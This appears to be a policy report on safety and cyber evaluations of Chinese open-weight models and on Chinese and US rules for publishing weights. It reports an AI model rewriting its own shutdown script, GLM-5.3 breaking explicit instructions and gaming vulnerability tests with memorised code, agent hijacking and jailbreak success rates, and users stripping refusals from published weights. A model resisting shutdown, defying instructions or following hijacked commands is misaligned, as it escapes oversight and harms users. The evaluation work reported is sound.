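Safety tests measure a model's ability and its compliance. Ability is how well it can do something dangerous, such as write an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer). Compliance is how often it goes along with harmful requests. A small model may comply with every harmful request without giving useful help, and a very capable model may refuse nearly all of them.

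Ability and compliance both matter for a closed model, since an attacker gains little from an ability that the developer's safeguards reliably block. Once the weights are public, compliance matters much less, because users can remove the refusals and keep the ability. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model. The tests used prompts alone, and altering the weights can only make misuse easier.

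A high refusal rate still deters people who lack the skill or patience to get around it, but sometimes little skill or patience is needed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

### The "twelve times" figure

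CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest on cyber and software engineering tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The evaluation also covered agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attack that hides instructions in emails, web pages or other material an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

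When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The hijacking and jailbreaking results have different implications for open release. Hijacking harms the person running the agent, who has no reason to remove the model's resistance to it, so that resistance remains useful after the model is downloaded. Resistance to jailbreaking restricts the person running the model, who can train it away. The hijacking result therefore matters mainly to DeepSeek's users, while the jailbreaking result matters to everyone else.

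CAISI has an interest in how these comparisons turn out. It is part of the Commerce Department and the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, and the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Its announcement of its 2025 report quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the report showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI has nevertheless published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that one US model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

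### How able the 2026 models are

CAISI combines results from many tests by estimating models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, much as Epoch AI does. The probability that a model solves a task is *p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the *θ* and *δ* values that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a points scale.

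On this scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. An increase of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. If V4-Pro has a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a little over a 75% chance.

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, a model about eight months older. In DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro matched models only two months older. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. A developer can report only the tests its model does well on, and a model may have seen public test questions during training. The V4-Pro evaluation covered ability and cost but not safeguards.

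CAISI's cyber results for GLM-5.2 show how far it was behind the leading closed models. Both columns give percentages.

| Model | Release | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | – | 32 (estimated from a subset) |

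ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI switched off the closed models' service-level safeguards so that filters would not lower their scores, which makes the table a reasonable comparison of ability.

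Two private security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results are more favourable than CAISI's but compatible with them, because finding a flaw is a different skill from turning it into a working attack. ExploitBench tells the model where the flaw is, so it measures only the second skill.

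AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and largely agreed with CAISI. On 70 short hacking tasks, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI estimates from these two comparisons that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

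Cost also matters because a cheaper model lets an attacker try more often. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Claude run, though V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so Moonshot could still have taken the results into account.

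K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month, which suggests that differences in set-up can move a score by a few points, though K3's lead is larger than that. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target machine. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

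The institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the strongest closed models had done so in six and seven.

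UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open, so the one success in ten does not mean K3 would succeed against a tenth of real companies. But an attacker with the weights can make as many attempts as their computers allow and improve the model between attempts.

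K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its overall cyber rating is less certain than other models' ratings because it comes from ExploitBench alone. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how someone words the request, so an attacker can get help by leaving out the motive. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then set it ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns of work on an exploit, and it refused none.

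In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would count as fully compliant, so the result does not measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. This is consistent with CAISI's finding if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, had no stated malicious purpose.

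Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The refusals show that the model was hard to misuse in the form SaferAI tested, but they also kept SaferAI from fully measuring how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. CAISI could avoid this problem because it had versions of the closed models without service-level safeguards, which an outside tester can get only with the developer's help.

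GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public agent-hijacking attacks tried against it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. The tailored test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. DeepSeek had done poorly in CAISI's hijacking tests less than a year earlier. Those tests used different attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the results show that susceptibility to hijacking is not a fixed feature of Chinese or open-weight models.

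### GLM-5.3

The next model, GLM-5.3, drew more scrutiny because it was much better at hacking and Z.ai published its weights in August 2026. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Those three required several dependent steps, such as using one compromised application to reach a company's internal services. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting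 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws the testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on original code it had memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original can spot a planted flaw by comparison, without the skill needed to find a new one. Irregular had seen this in closed models too, so high scores on such tests may overstate any model's ability to discover vulnerabilities.

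In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. This kind of failure bears on loss of control because the model broke instructions without being asked to. The tendency is likely to persist in most downloaded copies, since honest users may not know about it.

The harshest assessment of GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from a competitor, Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The article also cites CAISI's 17 September assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

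Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse, which makes Anthropic's finding more credible. But Irregular did not test the same techniques on Claude, so the claim that Claude resisted every attack rests on Anthropic's testing of its own product.

Fasano and colleagues also describe how a delay between closed and open models can help defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic also considers strong at building complete exploits. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use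 GLM-5.3 too.

### Tests by Chinese organisations

In its November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, Concordia AI found that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Because Concordia tested the same model both ways, the guardrails alone should account for the difference.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, and Concordia co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines, so the two organisations are not independent of each other. A company that pays for a test can usually influence its scope, though this one still reported an unfavourable result, a 40% rate of interference with a shutdown script. The assessment came about three months after DeepSeek released the weights, too late to affect the release decision.

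The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models against fixed risk thresholds instead of ranking them by country. The July 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that no tested model crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had passed the early-warning line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory issued a new version in February 2026, before the release of V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 or K3. The lack of red-line crossings in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models that have since done well on CAISI's cyber tests.

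Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Regular testing by a single organisation is useful because separate evaluations use different tasks and settings, so their scores are hard to compare. Concordia is a Chinese organisation testing US models, and its national setting could influence its work, much as CAISI's could. If the two agreed about a model, their findings would be stronger evidence together than either's alone.

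### Country or openness?

Most of these tests compare Chinese open-weight models with closed US ones. The two groups differ in both country and form of release, so either could explain a gap in their results.

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Qwen4-Max |
| **United States** | gpt-oss, Gemma, Nemotron, Inkling | Claude, GPT-5.5 |

A test that leaves out US open-weight models cannot show whether a gap between Chinese open-weight models and closed US models is due to open release or to differences between countries or individual developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese open-weight model answers 60% of harmful requests and a closed US model answers 10%. Nearly all of the gap would be due to open release if a US open-weight model answered 55%, but to differences between countries or developers if it answered 15%.

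In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed US models with service-level safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any. It did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, where the results might have been different. GLM-5.2 may have answered more biology questions because Z.ai trained it less thoroughly to refuse, because it had no filters, or for both reasons.

CAISI's set-up is right for measuring what a malicious user can get from each model as people use it. To compare how well developers train their models to refuse, CAISI could repeat the refusal tests on the closed models with their service-level safeguards off, as they already are when it measures ability.

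CAISI's 2025 evaluation comes closer to separating the effects of country and openness, because one of its four US models, gpt-oss, has open weights. With public jailbreaks, the US models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did, and openness cannot explain the gap. Nationality would not explain it well either, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2, also Chinese, later resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI and Z.ai put more effort into refusal training than DeepSeek had by 2025.

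US and Chinese open models may differ little in dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's own tests, DeepSeek and Moonshot models performed comparably to its gpt-oss on practical biology. Those results date from 2025, and the strongest Chinese open models have improved a great deal since.

Some writers already use the test results to argue for restrictions on Chinese models. An article in Just Security proposes US standards for trustworthy AI that would cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking and hidden backdoors, and would apply to open and closed models from any country. Based on the evidence to date, it predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2 is already a partial exception because of its resistance to public hijacking attacks. US open-weight models would have to meet the same standards without a developer's filters to protect them, so the success of Claude or GPT-5.5 with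 filters on does not show whether they could pass.

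## What the two governments require of open-weight releases

Neither China nor the United States requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before publishing its weights. Much of what officials in both countries have said about open models has no legal force. A binding duty is a legal requirement, whereas a voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can later drop. Governments also encourage open release in speeches and plans, and warn about it in guidance that companies don't have to follow. Reports that Beijing or Washington has "embraced" or "cracked down on" open AI often rest on a speech or a draft.

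### China's rules for public AI services

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

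Publishing weights alone therefore does not appear to trigger these duties. Moonshot has to comply to run its Kimi chatbot in China, but posting weights on Hugging Face does not count as providing a service to the Chinese public. The rules still affect published weights indirectly. Under a technical document from February 2024, providers who build on another company's foundation model are to choose one already filed with the authorities. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to build public products on its weights thus has a reason to file the model.

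Filing involves little testing for catastrophic risk. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, and most concern what a chatbot might say: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of individual rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses. A model could pass and still be good at writing exploits. In *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article by the staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, one contributor observes that the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities.

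### Registration before export

A second binding duty, under export law, dates from 16 October 2026. MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) bans the export of technologies in its first part and restricts the export of those in its longer second part. The commerce and science ministries now propose to add 23 AI technologies, including some large models and agents. The commerce ministry invited comments on the draft until 15 November. It also ordered exporters to register before exporting anything on the draft list, starting immediately and continuing until the revised catalogue takes effect (商务部, 2026).

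The order covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which an open-weight licence does for anyone who downloads the files. The ministry has explained how it would license publication, so it evidently regards publication as a form of export. Under the final rules, AI developers who publish their technology would receive automatic licences, which Xinhua says amount to export on declaration. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls.

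The draft would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are above that line, while Tencent's Hy4 is well below it. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives two further examples of the draft's thresholds: more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and performance among the world's top ten. These thresholds would cover many future Chinese flagship models, but a developer that published the weights would still qualify for the automatic licence.

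To register, an exporter gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement does not require evidence that a model is safe. Some of the required details are hard to give for a published file, because anyone could be the recipient. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to CCTV News's transcript of the ministry's answers to journalists.

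Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. That would be the first known use of the procedure for open models. The companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), so the claim rests on one account close to the government. If it is accurate, both companies completed the process within a week, which leaves little time for a serious safety assessment.

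The automatic licence would not cover models in the prohibited part of the catalogue. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security, and restrict the export of models trained on "important data", however small the model. It would also ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The ministry justifies the malicious-code ban partly by the danger of such tools reaching non-state attackers.

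The malicious-code entry's effect on open-weight releases depends on how officials interpret "technology". If the word covers only purpose-built hacking tools, the ban would not apply to general-purpose models. If it also covers any model that can write working malware, Z.ai could not lawfully publish a successor to GLM-5.3, and the export rule would become China's first legal red line for open weights. The narrow interpretation is more likely for now, because the broad one would conflict with the ministry's assurance that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

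The draft also treats hosted access differently from open weights. Customers abroad could keep using a restricted model through an app, website or API without an export licence, because the technology would stay in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of transfers. If the government later ended automatic licensing for open weights, Chinese companies could still sell access to their best models, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max.

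### Encouragement and warnings from Beijing

Xi Jinping gave open models their most prominent endorsement on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, when he called on countries to encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the same speech he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, and asked for assurance that AI "always remains under human control". These statements do not include instructions for developers on how to handle a particular model.

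Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading too much into the endorsement. The phrase "open source and openness" dates to China's 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, and referred then to sharing technology in general. Chinese leaders also routinely pair development with security. The 2023 measures commit the state to giving the two equal emphasis, so praise for openness does not negate a warning in the same document.

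The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, and for now it gives no official the power to stop a release. A national standards committee linked to the Cyberspace Administration published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The committee has also warned that flaws in open models are hard to repair. Chinese regulators have turned earlier guidance on generative AI into formal standards, so the framework may indicate what later rules will cover.

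China has no general AI law that could supply that power. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Those standards could in principle include a test before weights are published, but the announcement is a statement of intent and did not change the law on publishing models.

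### Is Beijing heading for security review?

Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China is converging on a three-level system. Developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in the country. The article appeared in *China Brief*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington.

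Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, presented the clearest version of the idea in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under his proposal, developers of basic open-source technology would file it with a regulator. Frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle remain closed. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any whose weights could help someone synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in systems.

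These are proposals from academics, as Cheung and Wang acknowledge. They have less evidence from officials, but it is more important. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, and that officials had raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, nothing had been decided that summer, and there were only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal.

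Webster thinks Beijing has not yet settled how to balance openness against control. The government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by informal pressure, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He concludes that officials did not regard these models as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could persuade them to restrict releases.

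Webster's inference holds only if officials knew what they were allowing. If nobody in government tests new models for hacking ability, as the ChinaTalk contributor suspects, then K3's release shows only that no one objected. However, the joint British and American assessment of K3 appeared before Moonshot published the weights, so the information was available.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models poses little danger, because few people have the computing power to run them at a scale that could threaten China, and the United States, which has that power, also has better models of its own. The engineer underestimates rented access, which several companies were already selling for K3 on the day its weights came out.

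Both articles date from August 2026, so the October draft is a fair test of them. The draft supports Cheung and Wang in one respect, by sorting AI technology into levels and using export law to control the largest models. But Chen's plan would send frontier weights to a security assessment, whereas the draft would give their developers an automatic licence. The predicted review has not come about, and Webster's description of an unresolved balance fits the draft better. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, similarly concludes that Beijing is leaving the flow of open models alone while making clear that it can stop it.

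Forecasts of what will happen when a Chinese developer matches Claude Mythos vary widely, even among people who follow Chinese policy full-time. Three members of ChinaTalk's staff put the chance of a release with minimal intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%, and a fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model to itself. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that Beijing might conclude, as Washington has, that such models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

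For *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, the October report that also counted safety results, SemiAnalysis reviewed 102 expert and official texts. The title is the firm's own forecast that China will not hold back its most advanced AI. The review is broader than a reading of one speech, but experts write far more freely than ministries regulate, and a count of texts treats a professor's proposal the same as an order. Holding back development is also different from reviewing weights, since a government could push for the most capable models possible and still forbid their publication.

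Yuyuan Tantian also makes a safety argument for openness. Testing a model for dangers costs far less than training it, so publishing the weights lets research institutes and government departments check it without the developer's permission. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, but only after publication, when the results could no longer stop the weights from spreading.

### Federal policy in the United States

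The Trump administration encouraged open weights in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan says open models are valuable to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and strategically important because they could become global standards. It recommends giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models. It also says the decision to publish is fundamentally up to the developer, and it does not make publication depend on the results of CAISI's evaluations.

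The United States also lacks the kind of export control that China is drafting. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was to take effect, and by August 2026 nothing had replaced it, Cheung and Wang report. The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 worked because Anthropic still controlled access to the models.

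That same month, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), but the administration has published too little about it to confirm this. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, links the exclusion to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, against suggestions that the administration might restrict Chinese open models.

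The exclusion could mean that the government examines a closed model but skips a similar open-weight one, even though the developer cannot withdraw the open-weight model after releasing it. MacCarthy points to Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

Defenders of the exclusion say a review would be pointless because users can strip the safeguards from published weights within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, for instance by training another model on their output. This understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and block them. A better reply is that if users can remove refusals, the government should test what the model can do without them, as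 OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The results would still be relevant to the decision to publish.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail a review. Critics object that copies would remain available abroad. He thinks a ban could still apply to platforms such as Hugging Face and to the cloud companies that rent out hardware, which would make a dangerous model harder for most people to get. It would do less to stop a state or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines. He therefore thinks cooperation with China is necessary and that the US could use access to its market as leverage.

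In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Of the six, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published open-weight language models discussed here under their own names. The known commitments apply to the company and set no conditions for releasing a particular model, so the accord affects published weights only indirectly. For example, an auditor could examine how OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss if the minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 call for it. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes the weights of its flagship model, is not among the six.

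Congress has passed no law on open-weight releases, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from Transformer, describes three pending proposals that would let the government block dangerous models.

### California and New York

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines deployment as making such a model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. That wording includes publishing the weights.

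A developer of any size must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model above the threshold. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and publish a framework for managing that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The causes it lists include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control.

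SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives some voluntary limits on release legal force, but it does not itself forbid publishing a dangerous model. If a company's framework rules out publishing high-risk models and the company publishes one anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation. A company with a cautious framework therefore has a stricter legal duty than one that promised little, though it can change the framework before releasing the model if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

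The computing threshold also excludes some of the models discussed here. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, close to the maximum for the usual number format, that comes to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is less than a tenth of the threshold, so SB 53 would not have required a report on the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same approach. Its definition of deployment also covers models that others may modify and copy. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to a million dollars. The legislature's original version would have barred large developers from deploying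 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed to replace this ban with disclosure duties.

Incident reporting works less well for open weights under either law, because a developer may learn only from the news that someone used a private copy in an attack. The laws are even harder to enforce abroad. Their wording may cover a Chinese developer that publishes a large enough model on a US platform, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

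### The House report on Chinese models

The Republican chairs of two House committees criticised US companies on 20 November 2026 for building on Chinese open-weight models. The Record describes their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, and attributes the models' popularity to low prices, easy customisation and good performance. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Companies do not have to act on these warnings or recommendations.

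Most of this concerns supply-chain risks to American organisations that depend on a Chinese model, which might contain a hidden flaw or be hard to replace. Catastrophic risk from open release comes mainly from what other people could do with the same files. A ban on GLM-5.3 in federal contracts would protect an agency from flaws in the model, but a criminal group could still download it and use it to attack that agency. An American open model with the same hacking ability would satisfy the chairs' recommendation and be just as useful to the attackers.

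The two concerns overlap in critical infrastructure. If many power companies ran agents built on the same model, an attacker could use a single hidden weakness to disrupt them all at once. CAISI's tests of agent hijacking are a better guide to this danger than a model's country of origin, since Chinese models have done both well and badly on them.

### Before dangerous weights are published

The table lists the legal requirements, as of early December 2026, for a developer whose own tests show that a model could help cause a catastrophe. It leaves out voluntary company policies such as DeepSeek's.

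| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **What must the developer do before publishing?** | Register with the commerce ministry if the model is on the draft export list. A security assessment is required only for a public service in China. | No federal duty. California requires a transparency report for models above 10²⁶ operations, plus a risk framework and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from large developers. New York's duties begin in January 2027. |
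| **Who checks?** | The exporter judges whether the model is on the list, and the ministry receives the registration. No known rule requires a safety test of the weights. | The developer assesses its own model. California's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. The voluntary federal review apparently leaves out open weights. |
| **What happens if it does not comply?** | The October announcement sets no penalty of its own. Once the catalogue is final, exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can bring fines or prosecution. Officials can also apply informal pressure. | California can seek up to a million dollars per violation. A developer that makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework can publish the model lawfully. |

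## Whether a release choice shows how a developer regards catastrophic risk

In both countries, the law mostly leaves the decision to publish weights to the company. Judging a company's concern about catastrophic risk by that decision alone leaves out the results of safety tests. DeepSeek and Moonshot would count as less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic because they publish their best weights and the other two withhold theirs, whatever the tests found.

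Inferring a developer's view of catastrophic risk from its release choices assumes that concern about that risk, or a lack of it, decides whether the developer publishes its model weights. It also assumes that publishing weights raises the risk and that developers know this. A company that believed open weights made the world safer might publish them because it was worried about catastrophic risk.

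### Reasons to publish

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said DeepSeek's success with R1 showed Z.ai's leaders that the company could become famous by publishing weights and still earn money from its API. According to Cheung and Wang, he also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market because customers there would not accept its API.

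Foreign demand has since grown. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Publishing weights can therefore win users, but some developers may have published for other reasons.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, changed his view of publishing models as his company's position changed. In March 2024, before Moonshot published its Kimi models, he said that giving away a leading model would very likely be irrational and that laggards might do it instead. In August 2025, after the release of Kimi K2, he called publication a mixture of conviction and market strategy. He said it did not improve the underlying model but brought in customers such as start-ups building legal software. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) collects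 these remarks in a survey of possible motives.

Yang's 2024 rule fits Meta, which withheld the weights of its flagship model as it returned to the leading group. It fits Moonshot less well, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though only one model scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index at launch.

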